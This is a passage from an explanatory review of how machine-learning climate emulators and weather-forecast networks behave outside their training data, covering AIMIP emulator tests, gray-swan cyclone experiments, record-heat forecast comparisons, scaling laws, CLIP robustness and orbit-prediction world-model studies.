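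With the sea 4 K warmer and CO₂ at historical levels, ACE2-SHiELD had cooled the land, much as a related emulator did in AIMIP. The new emulator's temperature response differed from SHiELD's by a global root-mean-square of only 0.22 K. The comparison emulator did better than ACE2-SHiELD but worse than the new one. In the easier test, with CO₂ fixed at its 1979 level, it did almost as well as the new emulator near the surface, though its stratosphere was too cold. The wider range of climates and the newer network design therefore explain some of the improvement, but the emulator needed the random runs to be accurate in the harder test.

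The team also built energy conservation into the emulator by correcting the temperature after each step so that the atmosphere's total energy balanced. When CO₂ suddenly quadrupled, this correction slowed the emulator's unrealistically fast response, but not enough. An emulator trained with the random runs responded at the right speed and nearly conserved energy without the correction. Many wrong responses can conserve energy, because conservation constrains only the total, not how the energy is distributed or how quickly the air warms.

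Like Rasp's third network, the new emulator worked because its training data covered the conditions of the test. The random runs included seas up to 5 K warmer than usual, so the test at 4 K was no longer much of an extrapolation in sea temperature. Its success therefore does not show that it can handle conditions beyond its training data. It also reproduces SHiELD's errors, because all its training data came from SHiELD. Even in a familiar climate, one of four 1,000-year runs was stable for about 500 years and then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years for no physical reason.

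### Hiding inputs during training

Yermakov and colleagues tried another repair, which needs no new simulations. They followed the AIMIP rules, so their emulator trained on ERA5 without CO₂, and they wanted it to learn the warming trend from the sea temperatures. They used masking, which discourages a network from relying too heavily on any single input. At each training step, they replaced between 0 and 20 of the network's 44 input fields with their average values. The network still had to predict every output, including the masked fields.

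The team combined masking with a change to the temperature inputs. They subtracted the global average surface temperature from every temperature field and gave the network that average as a separate input. If the average is 288 K and a place is at 300 K, the network receives 12 K for that place. If everywhere warms by 4 K, the network still receives 12 K, so most of the inputs stay within the training range and only the global average leaves it.

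The table gives the errors in global near-surface temperature for 2015 to 2024. The trend error is the emulator's warming trend minus the real one, so a negative number means too little warming. The team trained each coarse model (4-degree grid) five times with different seeds, and the table gives the average. They trained each detailed model (1-degree grid) only once.

| Training method | Detailed: typical error (K) | Detailed: trend error (K per decade) | Coarse: typical error (K) | Coarse: trend error (K per decade) |
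|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.51 | −0.34 |
| Masking only | 0.51 | −0.24 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| Average subtracted only | 0.40 | −0.28 | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| Both changes | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.20 |

With the average subtracted, masking reduced the detailed model's trend error by about a third, from −0.28 to −0.18 K per decade, but the model still warmed too slowly. Without the subtraction, masking raised the typical error from 0.30 to 0.51 K.

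The results from the coarse models make the benefit of masking look less certain. With the average subtracted, masking improved their trend error only from −0.23 to −0.20, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds of about 0.04. Subtracting the average helped the coarse models more than masking did, but in the detailed models, subtracting the average without masking increased the typical error. Each detailed model was run only once, so we cannot tell how much of this difference is due to the random seed. Masking also worsened both the detailed and the coarse models' predictions of the total water in the air during the test period.

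Another limit of masking, which Clark's simulations do not share, is that it cannot show which of two inputs matters if they always vary together in the training data. Hiding one at random trains the network to predict from the other, so in the two-input example the weights would tend to become equal, whichever input was the true cause. Masking can make a network less dependent on one input, but identifying the cause requires different data or outside knowledge.

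### Do emulators learn only correlations?

In *AI and climate modeling update* (November 2026), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt proposed a general explanation for results like those of AIMIP. He argued that emulators learn correlations rather than physics, and that their predictions depend on those correlations persisting.

One of those correlations is persistence, the tendency of weather to change little over a few hours. Schmidt gives the example of an emulator that has learned from ERA5 that little usually changes from one step to the next. If someone suddenly raises the ocean temperature, the emulator keeps predicting the old air temperature, while a physics-based model would warm the air.

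A simple example shows why the training data allow this. Suppose the air actually closes 10% of the gap between its own temperature and the sea's every six hours. If the two are nearly equal throughout the training data, there is hardly any gap to close, so a rule that predicts no change fits almost as well as the true one. If the sea then became 4 K warmer overnight, the air would warm by 0.4 K in the first six hours and by about 3.5 K within five days, but the no-change rule would still predict no warming.

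Persistence could explain why some AIMIP models warmed too little, but not why they cooled the land. It also cannot apply to cBottle-1.3, which cooled the land even though it generates each state of the atmosphere from the sea temperature and other inputs, without using the previous state. ACE2-SOM had the opposite fault of changing too quickly when CO₂ quadrupled. Schmidt's broader claim fits all these cases better than his example does. In ACE2-SOM's training data, high CO₂ occurred only together with a warm climate, and the model continued to predict them together.

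Schmidt also reports workshop results, not yet published, which suggest that training on complicated, nearly random changes in quantities such as ocean temperature may help an emulator separate causes from correlations. Such changes are physically unrealistic, and modellers would have to run their physics-based models very differently to produce the data. Clark's random CO₂ runs are a successful example of this approach.

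But their success also blurs the contrast between physics and correlations. Clark's emulator, too, learned only relations in its training data, yet it responded correctly to a warmer sea. The conditions the data covered matter more than whether we call the result physics.

### An ocean emulator 6,000 years in the past

Emulators can respond correctly to some conditions they have not seen. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a simulated pre-industrial climate. They then ran it with the winds, surface heating and sunlight of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different and sunlight was spread differently over the seasons. The physics-based model that produced the training data had also simulated the mid-Holocene, so the team could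 compare the emulator's results with that simulation.

The emulator reproduced much of the pattern of change. Its changes had a correlation with the correct ones of 0.84 for the seasonal cycle of surface temperature in the tropical Pacific, and 0.87 for the difference between spring and autumn in the upper 500 metres of the Pacific. But they had only 66% of the correct amplitude. A second emulator, trained on the mid-Holocene, had a similar shortfall when it calculated the same difference between the two climates. When each emulator simulated only the climate it was trained on, their simulations differed by almost exactly the right amount, so the shortfall came from moving to an unfamiliar climate.

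The emulator received the heat entering the ocean at each point, so its inputs might already have contained part of the answer. To check this, Subel and Zanna built two simpler models that used the surface conditions but not the state of the ocean below. One was a linear formula for each location, and the other was a network similar to the emulator. Their correlations for the seasonal change in the upper 500 metres were only 0.13 and 0.27, respectively, so the emulator must have learned something about how the ocean itself evolves. For the underwater structure of strong El Niños, however, the simpler network did practically as well as the emulator (0.88 compared with 0.89), so that result isn't evidence of such learning.

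The mid-Holocene was new to the emulator, but in every region that the team examined, at most 0.01% of its temperatures and salt levels were outside the range of the pre-industrial simulation. In a simulation of global warming, around the time when CO₂ had doubled, up to 0.7% were outside that range. The mid-Holocene test was therefore much closer to interpolation than the AIMIP test with a 4 K warmer sea or a forecast of record-breaking weather. It supports the view that an emulator can handle a new arrangement of familiar conditions, but it does not contradict the failures in warmer climates.

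These percentages are only a rough measure of how unfamiliar a climate is. They are based on each value separately, so they would not include a new combination of familiar values, such as a warm sea with low CO₂. Even if only 0.7% of values are outside the range, they could all be in the same few places, where the emulator would have no relevant examples.

The emulator also failed to reproduce slow changes in the deep ocean. Its response to the mid-Holocene became worse late in training, so the team reported results from an earlier stage. They could see this decline only because they had the correct answer for the mid-Holocene. Most developers would have only the errors on the pre-industrial climate, and these did not indicate which stage of training gave the best response to a new climate.

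## Can a network forecast events more extreme than those it was trained on?

The ocean emulator had not been trained on the mid-Holocene climate, but nearly all mid-Holocene temperatures lay within the range of its training data. A record-breaking storm or heatwave falls outside the range of the training data, at least locally. Researchers call a weather event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain nothing as strong.

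Many weather networks learn from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that the AIMIP models used. A typical network takes in the state of the whole atmosphere, predicts its state six hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. When scores are averaged over many forecasts, such networks now match or beat physics-based forecasts. Extreme events are too rare to have much effect on an average, so researchers have to test forecasts of them separately.

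### A network that had never seen a strong cyclone

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network can learn about strong tropical cyclones from weak ones. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre. The team used FourCastNet, a weather network that takes relatively little compute to train. They made five versions of its 1979 to 2015 training set and trained five networks on each, using different random seeds.

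They then ran the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, the team's threshold for Category 5. (Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.) For the last two training sets in the table, the results are for storms in the ocean basin whose strong cyclones were removed from that set.

| Training set | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
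|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Randomly reduced | 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | All times with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also 25% of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | The same, but only for that basin | Every storm intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
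| None in the North Atlantic | The same, but only for that basin | Every storm intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 and above, so the networks trained without strong cyclones learned only from Categories 1 and 2. The randomly reduced set shows that losing a quarter of the data did little harm in itself.

Networks trained without strong cyclones failed to predict how quickly Hurricane Lee strengthened in 2023, when its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. In all their forecasts, the storm weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm. Networks trained on data that included strong cyclones predicted the strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and the storm's pressure fell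 below 970 hPa in almost all their forecasts.

The results for all 20 storms were similar. When a forecast started from a weak storm, the predicted intensification slowed sharply as the pressure approached 988 hPa. When it started from a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in training, the networks predicted that the storm would weaken towards intensities seen in training. Ordinary tests did not reveal this failure, because these networks did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms, which depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

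The team's method of removing data may have made the failure worse. They removed every time at which the pressure was below 988 hPa, along with the 12 hours before it. A storm at 992 hPa therefore stayed in the training set unless it deepened past 988 hPa within 12 hours. A network could learn from such examples that storms stop intensifying near 988 hPa. This is a selection effect like the one with the horror films in the first section. The effect should be weaker in an ordinary training set, because few storms there come close in strength to the strongest one.

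These networks' training data contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but those did not help, apparently because their winds relate differently to pressure than a tropical cyclone's do. Warm, moist air powers a tropical cyclone, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, and their winds can be weak even where the pressure is low.

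Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped much more. About half of the cyclones removed from the whole globe were in the western Pacific, yet networks trained without those western Pacific storms still predicted that all 13 storms tested there would intensify. For 3 of the 13, they did as well as networks trained on the full set. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs contain clues to location, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. They suggest that the remaining gap may exist because the reduced training sets had fewer strong storms.

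The team also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards nearly balances the forces from the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the networks had trained on strong cyclones. Obeying the law therefore can't explain why some networks succeeded, and forcing a network to obey it might not help with unfamiliar storms.

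### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai Airport in 24 hours, as much as it normally gets in a year and a half, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 by 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm between 1979 and 2021.

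GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, another network trained on ERA5, got the time and place right five days ahead but predicted less than 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined two ways in which a network could succeed in such a case:

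- Extrapolation, in their narrower sense of the word, means learning from weaker events of the same kind in the same region.
- Translocation means learning from similar events in other regions that were at least as strong.

Around Dubai that day, the combination of southerly wind and humidity brought more moisture northwards than at any time in the training data for the region, though neither was unprecedented on its own. Elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north, the team found many storms in the training data with similar dynamics and at least as much rain, even after excluding tropical cyclones.

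Translocation is therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. The team calculated which inputs affect GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast for Dubai and found some influence from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This shows which parts of the current weather the network uses, but not which training examples it learned from. A better reason to expect translocation is that GraphCast applies the same weights at every point on its grid, so training on a storm over Japan changes the weights that later produce a forecast for Dubai. The team could have tested this directly by retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, as it had done with FourCastNet, but considered this too expensive.

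A network can also fail on storms similar to those in its training data, as FuXi's forecast shows. GraphCast did poorly on the five heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which all brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours. These amounts were within the range of the training data for the whole hemisphere, but at the upper end, where examples are rare.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Conclusions from single events may not generalise, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every local record over land (excluding Antarctica) in 2020. They divided the land into 244,450 grid cells and counted a record whenever a value in ERA5 went beyond anything in that cell in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records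 are not all independent, because a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days, but the team found the same pattern in 2018.

They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a detailed physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks predicted wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than every network at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days.

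The networks predicted too few records, and those they did predict were too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES's errors stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew only slightly for heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if their forecasts for each place had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, while physical equations have no such limit.

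### Why the best single forecast misses records

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that much of the reported deficit comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. The networks in Zhang's study each produce one forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median, usually also a moderate value. HRES, by contrast, is a single simulation of how the weather could develop.

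Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 36 or 40 degrees, with equal probability, and the local record is 39. If we forecast a temperature f, the expected squared error is

½(f − 36)² + ½(f − 40)² = (f − 38)² + 4

This is smallest at f = 38. The forecast is then 2 degrees too low whenever 40 occurs, and it never predicts a record, although records occur half the time. The forecaster in this example knows the exact probabilities, so gaps in the training data don't cause the shortfall.

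Even the best possible forecast can have errors that grow as events become more extreme. Suppose a temperature's departure from normal is the sum of a predictable part, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and an unpredictable part, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves, the best forecast, by squared or absolute error, captures on average 9/(9 + 4), or 69%, of any departure. It is 3.1 degrees too low on average on days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, and 4 degrees too low on days 13 degrees above normal. A nearly linear increase in error therefore does not show that a network has a cap on the values it can forecast.

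These examples explain only part of Zhang's result. Suppose HRES picked its forecast at random from the same two possibilities, 36 and 40 degrees. On days that reached 40, it would predict 40 half the time and 36 otherwise. On average it would be 2 degrees too low, the same as a constant forecast of 38, but its root-mean-square error would be higher, at 2.8 degrees instead of 2. For HRES to do better on records, it must have had more information, produced stronger extremes than the evidence justified, or had an easier test.

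*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Biegert and colleagues in which single-forecast networks often contained more information about extremes than HRES, once both had received the same statistical correction. This counts against the idea that HRES had more information. In Wessel's data for 2022, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random ensemble member would be above it in about half. HRES may have had better information than the ensemble, or it may have tended to forecast higher temperatures.

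Zhang's team also judged the forecasts against different data. They selected the records with ERA5 and judged the networks against it, but they judged HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather, in which the same heat and cold records were slightly less extreme. Van Velthoven's team found that changing only the reference data can reverse the ranking of the 2020 forecasts. But when Zhang's team compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather using only ECMWF's estimate, HRES still did better.

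HRES also had smaller errors than GraphCast in the cases where both forecasts predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. There were far fewer of these cases, but selecting them by forecast avoids penalising a model for predicting the average of the possible outcomes, as selecting by outcome does. This suggests that the selection method does not fully explain GraphCast's larger errors.

### Comparing ranges of forecasts

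A fairer test uses probabilistic networks, which produce an ensemble, or set of possible forecasts. In the two-temperature example, a good ensemble has half its members at 36 degrees and half at 40, so it gives a 50% chance of a record. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. The ensemble scores 0.25 either way, while a single forecast of 38, treated as a 0% chance of a record, scores 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. Exaggerating the chance of a record also raises the average score.

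Wessel and colleagues compared two probabilistic networks, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (a version of GenCast), with ECMWF's ensemble, both uncorrected and after a standard statistical correction, on land temperatures in 2022. The table gives the improvement in the Brier score over the uncorrected ensemble for heat records three days ahead. It also gives the share of records hotter than every member of the ensemble, for forecasts of up to five days.

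| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's complete misses, which means many of them happened because the ensemble was too cool or too narrow. But the corrected ensemble predicted about 40% more records than occurred, while WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number.

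One weakness of this test is that Wessel's team defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017, while the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 in the public archive come from a version trained on data up to 2021. Some of the 2022 records may therefore have been no hotter than days in the network's training data for the same place.

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only values more extreme than any from 1979 to 2021. They tested four probabilistic networks on forecasts of heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They measured the margin by which each value broke the old record and divided it by the usual year-to-year variation in that place. Judged against ERA5, the networks beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage on heat grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based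 ensemble predicted large records too often. Their advantage on wind shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

The two studies differ on how the physics-based ensemble fails. Wessel's team found that it predicted too few heat records when judged against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather, while Van Velthoven's finding is for larger margins and uses ERA5. The networks' advantage on heat appears with both references, so it is more convincing than either explanation of the ensemble's errors.

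### Cyclone paths and cyclone winds

Probabilistic networks have improved forecasts of where tropical cyclones go more than forecasts of how strong they get. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three such networks on a total of 178 cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots (119 km/h). FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the team could score. The operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. The advantage was smaller for 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, where an earlier version of GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble by this measure for 68% of storms and FourCastNet 3 did for 58%.

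However, FGN and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak, especially in the earlier part of the forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble came closer. Averaging cannot explain this, because the team took the strongest wind in each ensemble member before calculating the mean.

The training data probably contributed to this underestimation, because ERA5 itself underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones. Both networks were trained on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational data, which has stronger winds, but their predicted wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's. The 178 cyclones were not selected for being unprecedented, so the study shows that the networks underestimate the strength of storms in general, not how they would handle a storm stronger than any in their training data.

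### Unprecedented locally or everywhere?

On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London passed 40°C for the first time on record. That is an ordinary summer temperature in Kuwait. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that an event can be unprecedented in one place but have precedents elsewhere in a global model's training data. The studies by Zhang, Wessel and Van Velthoven all define records locally, so good scores on them may partly reflect what the networks learned from similar events in other places. The scores don't show that a network can predict temperatures beyond any in its training data.

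This also weakens Zhang's explanation of the networks' errors. Many weather networks scale each input by its global average and spread, so 40 degrees in London is not an extreme input value. Any cap would therefore have to depend on the place. The probabilistic networks' results on heat suggest that such a cap is not a general property of networks trained on past weather. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now also evaluating probabilistic networks.

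Squared error cannot explain why some networks failed in the cyclone-removal experiment, because Sun's team trained them in the same way as the networks that succeeded. But the team tested only one network design, which produces a single forecast rather than probabilities, and their method of removing storms may have exaggerated the failure. A probabilistic network might do better, although we have no obvious reason to expect it to assign accurate probabilities to a kind of storm absent from its training data.

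An experiment with rainfall gives some evidence that a network can go beyond the extremes in its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates possible storms. Its developers removed 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained it on the rest. Given only the initial rainfall of each removed storm and a signal that the storm belonged to an extreme type, StormGen produced many storms beyond the boundary of its training data. But the signal already identified the storms as extreme, and some of the removed storms may have been new only in their combination of duration and intensity.

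A network can also produce an extreme value without predicting it correctly. A few forecasts from Sun's network trained without strong cyclones did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradient descent to adjust a forecast's starting weather instead of the network's weights. With small changes, they turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022 into a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's and had a pressure more than 20 hPa lower. No observation can confirm that such a storm would develop this way.

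Success with heat may not carry over to cyclones. A network can learn about hot air from many regions, but it can learn about the strongest tropical cyclones only from other strong tropical cyclones, and a storm that exceeded all of them would have no equivalent elsewhere. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of Zhang's study, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The later studies give good reason to doubt this for the accuracy of heat forecasts over land, but it still seems right for the peak winds of cyclones. Most weather networks also need a physics-based system to work out the current state of the atmosphere before they can start a forecast.

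The distinction also matters for climate emulators, apart from their difficulties with a uniformly warmer ocean. One reason to build emulators is to estimate how often very rare storms occur, since they can simulate thousands of years with little computing. Sun's team warns that if an emulator cannot learn about the strongest cyclones from weaker ones, running it for longer will not provide reliable information about them. A thousand simulated years could contain many more storms than the few decades of training data, but still none as strong as the rarest real storms.

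## Does training on far more data remove the problem?

Weather networks learn from a few decades of detailed records, and nobody can go back and collect more. Developers of language and image models can train them on trillions of words and billions of pictures from the internet. Adding data usually makes these models better at their training task, but whether it also makes them rely less on spurious patterns depends on what the added data contain.

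### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a network's loss falls as the network and its training data grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used one for language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and L is the average cross-entropy per token on new text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The team's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though a later re-analysis found somewhat different values.

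For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. With ten times as much data, the last term shrinks to 0.086 and the loss to 1.859. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.6%.

This prediction applies to new text from the same mixture of sources as the training text. It is also an average, so rare kinds of text hardly affect it. If one token in a million comes from text on which the model does very badly, with a loss of 10 instead of 2, that adds only 0.000008 to L. A model could fail completely on such text and still follow the scaling law.

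D is also just a count of tokens, regardless of their content. We can use "coverage" to mean the range of conditions, and combinations of conditions, in the training data. More data from the same source can extend coverage only to cases that the source contains. If a case occurs once in a million examples, a set of 1,000 examples will almost certainly not include it, while a set of a billion will include it about 1,000 times. If the source excludes the case, neither set will include it.

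### Quantity and coverage in image models

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. Its accuracy fell much less than that of earlier networks when the test pictures changed. One example is ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet. Most networks trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set, while CLIP scored about 6 points lower.

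Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the amount of data, the mix of pictures, the use of language in training, its use in testing, and the loss function. Because networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on changed pictures too, they measured effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on the changed pictures minus the accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet score. For example, an ImageNet-trained network with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would get about 63% on ImageNetV2. If another network with 75% on ImageNet got 69% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness would be 6 points.

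Earlier studies had ruled out the amount of data as the cause of differences in effective robustness. When researchers trained networks on random subsets of a training set, accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same.

To test the role of language, Fang's team found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one set of networks to match these pictures with their captions, as CLIP does, and another to predict the ordinary category labels. Both sets followed roughly the same trend as other ImageNet networks, so the captions had added little or no robustness. The team also trained a network without a language model on a more varied collection of 15 million captioned pictures. They trained it first on the pictures alone, then on labels made by searching the captions for category names. It did about as well as a network trained with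 CLIP's method on the same collection.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training pictures. Language helped only indirectly, since developers can collect captioned pictures without sorting them into categories by hand. The networks trained on ImageNet captions reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the result may not carry over fully to networks as accurate as CLIP. The experiments also don't show why the choice of pictures matters. A diverse collection might teach a network to recognise objects in unfamiliar styles, or it might already contain the sketches and paintings that the tests use.

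Later work by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues supports both possibilities to some extent. In 2023, they removed pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures, until the remaining pictures were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet is. CLIP models trained on this reduced set did worse on some tests but remained fairly robust overall. In 2024, they separated photographs from drawings and other artwork. Models trained only on the photographs did much worse on artwork, so much of the apparent robustness had come from artwork in the training data. The first study probably found a smaller effect because removing the closest matches still left many other drawings.

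### How many examples does a concept need?

A dataset can include a few examples of something without covering it well. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and colleagues estimated how often concepts, such as a species of bird or a model of aircraft, appeared in image-text collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs. They compared these frequencies with how well models performed on the same concepts in 17 classification datasets and in tests of image search and image generation. These tests are called zero-shot because the models receive no training on the test task.

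Performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If ten times as many examples add 10 percentage points, a concept with 1,000 examples and 40% accuracy would need a million examples to reach 70%. Making the whole dataset ten times larger without changing its mix would add only 10 points for each concept, so rare concepts would stay as far behind common ones as before.

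This relation is a correlation, and common concepts may also be easier to recognise or have more accurate captions. The trend remained after the team accounted for similarity between training and test pictures, so near-copies of the test pictures are unlikely to explain it. The other two explanations are still possible.

The trend would be a more serious problem if a network needed separate examples of every combination of concepts. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in 2025 with pictures that combined objects never seen together in the training data. They could predict CLIP's performance on these pictures from how often the individual objects occurred, which suggests that CLIP had learned the objects separately. But Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie found in the same year that CLIP recognised even common objects less accurately in unusual combinations. Its accuracy was 14 percentage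 points lower on the least typical 5% of combinations than on the most typical 5%. A network trained on a large collection may therefore recognise a cow on a beach, but less reliably than a cow on grass.

### Ten million solar systems

The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is a useful test of whether a large amount of data is enough, because it used 20 billion training tokens generated from a known law. The tokens described simulated solar systems with up to ten planets, at intervals of a week or six months. The network predicted positions almost perfectly but did not learn Newton's law of gravitation.

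The team then gave it the correct forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and trained it to fill in the rest. It did so poorly. They repeated the test with the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For one sample of systems, the formula that best described the network's answers was

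F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

in which distance plays no part. The examples themselves were sufficient, because the comparison model that did recover the law simply averaged the two most similar known cases.

A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network cannot work out the exact force from positions alone. To allow for this, the team included two known forces from each test system in the further training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions reveal more about their masses, and again got a wrong formula.

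Vafa's experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. The team trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, and nearly all the moves the networks predicted were legal. When the team trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the boards they produced often had the wrong pieces but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, so a network can predict moves well without fully distinguishing the boards. Similarly, a network can predict a planet's next position without learning a general rule for forces.

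Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in agents that learn to control simple simulated devices and predict how the devices will move. Two of the three methods they tested earned high rewards even when their predictions were inaccurate a few steps ahead. For a pole balanced on a cart, predictions from camera images went wrong within 0.6 seconds. But the test used random actions, which may have led to states the trained agents rarely visited, so distribution shift could explain part of the error.

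### Would more orbits have helped?

In their reply, also described in the first section, Liu and colleagues partly blame the 7,000 separate bins for each coordinate. They checked how well the network had learned the order of the bins by looking for a direction in its internal codes that matched the true coordinate. After training on all 20 billion tokens, the match had an R² of only about 0.86, so even a circular orbit looked like a set of fuzzy clouds.

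The team then measured how much data this map needs, using a simpler task in which a point swings back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, this scaling law stopped holding as the data grew towards 100 million tokens, and the map improved much more slowly. Reducing the number of bins to 128 improved the map greatly. Liu's continuous coordinates removed the need for a map.

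A much smaller dataset can be enough if the network's structure suits the problem. In 2022, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from thirty years of positions in the real solar system. They used a network that calculates a force between each pair of bodies, and they built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. These choices supplied a large part of the answer, but the network still had to learn how the force depends on distance and estimate the masses.

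Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept Vafa's method of predicting coordinate bins but also trained the network to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The extra task improved forecasts of the planet's position, although the network did not use its estimate of angular momentum when forecasting. They also found that better estimates of a physical quantity did not always lead to better long forecasts.

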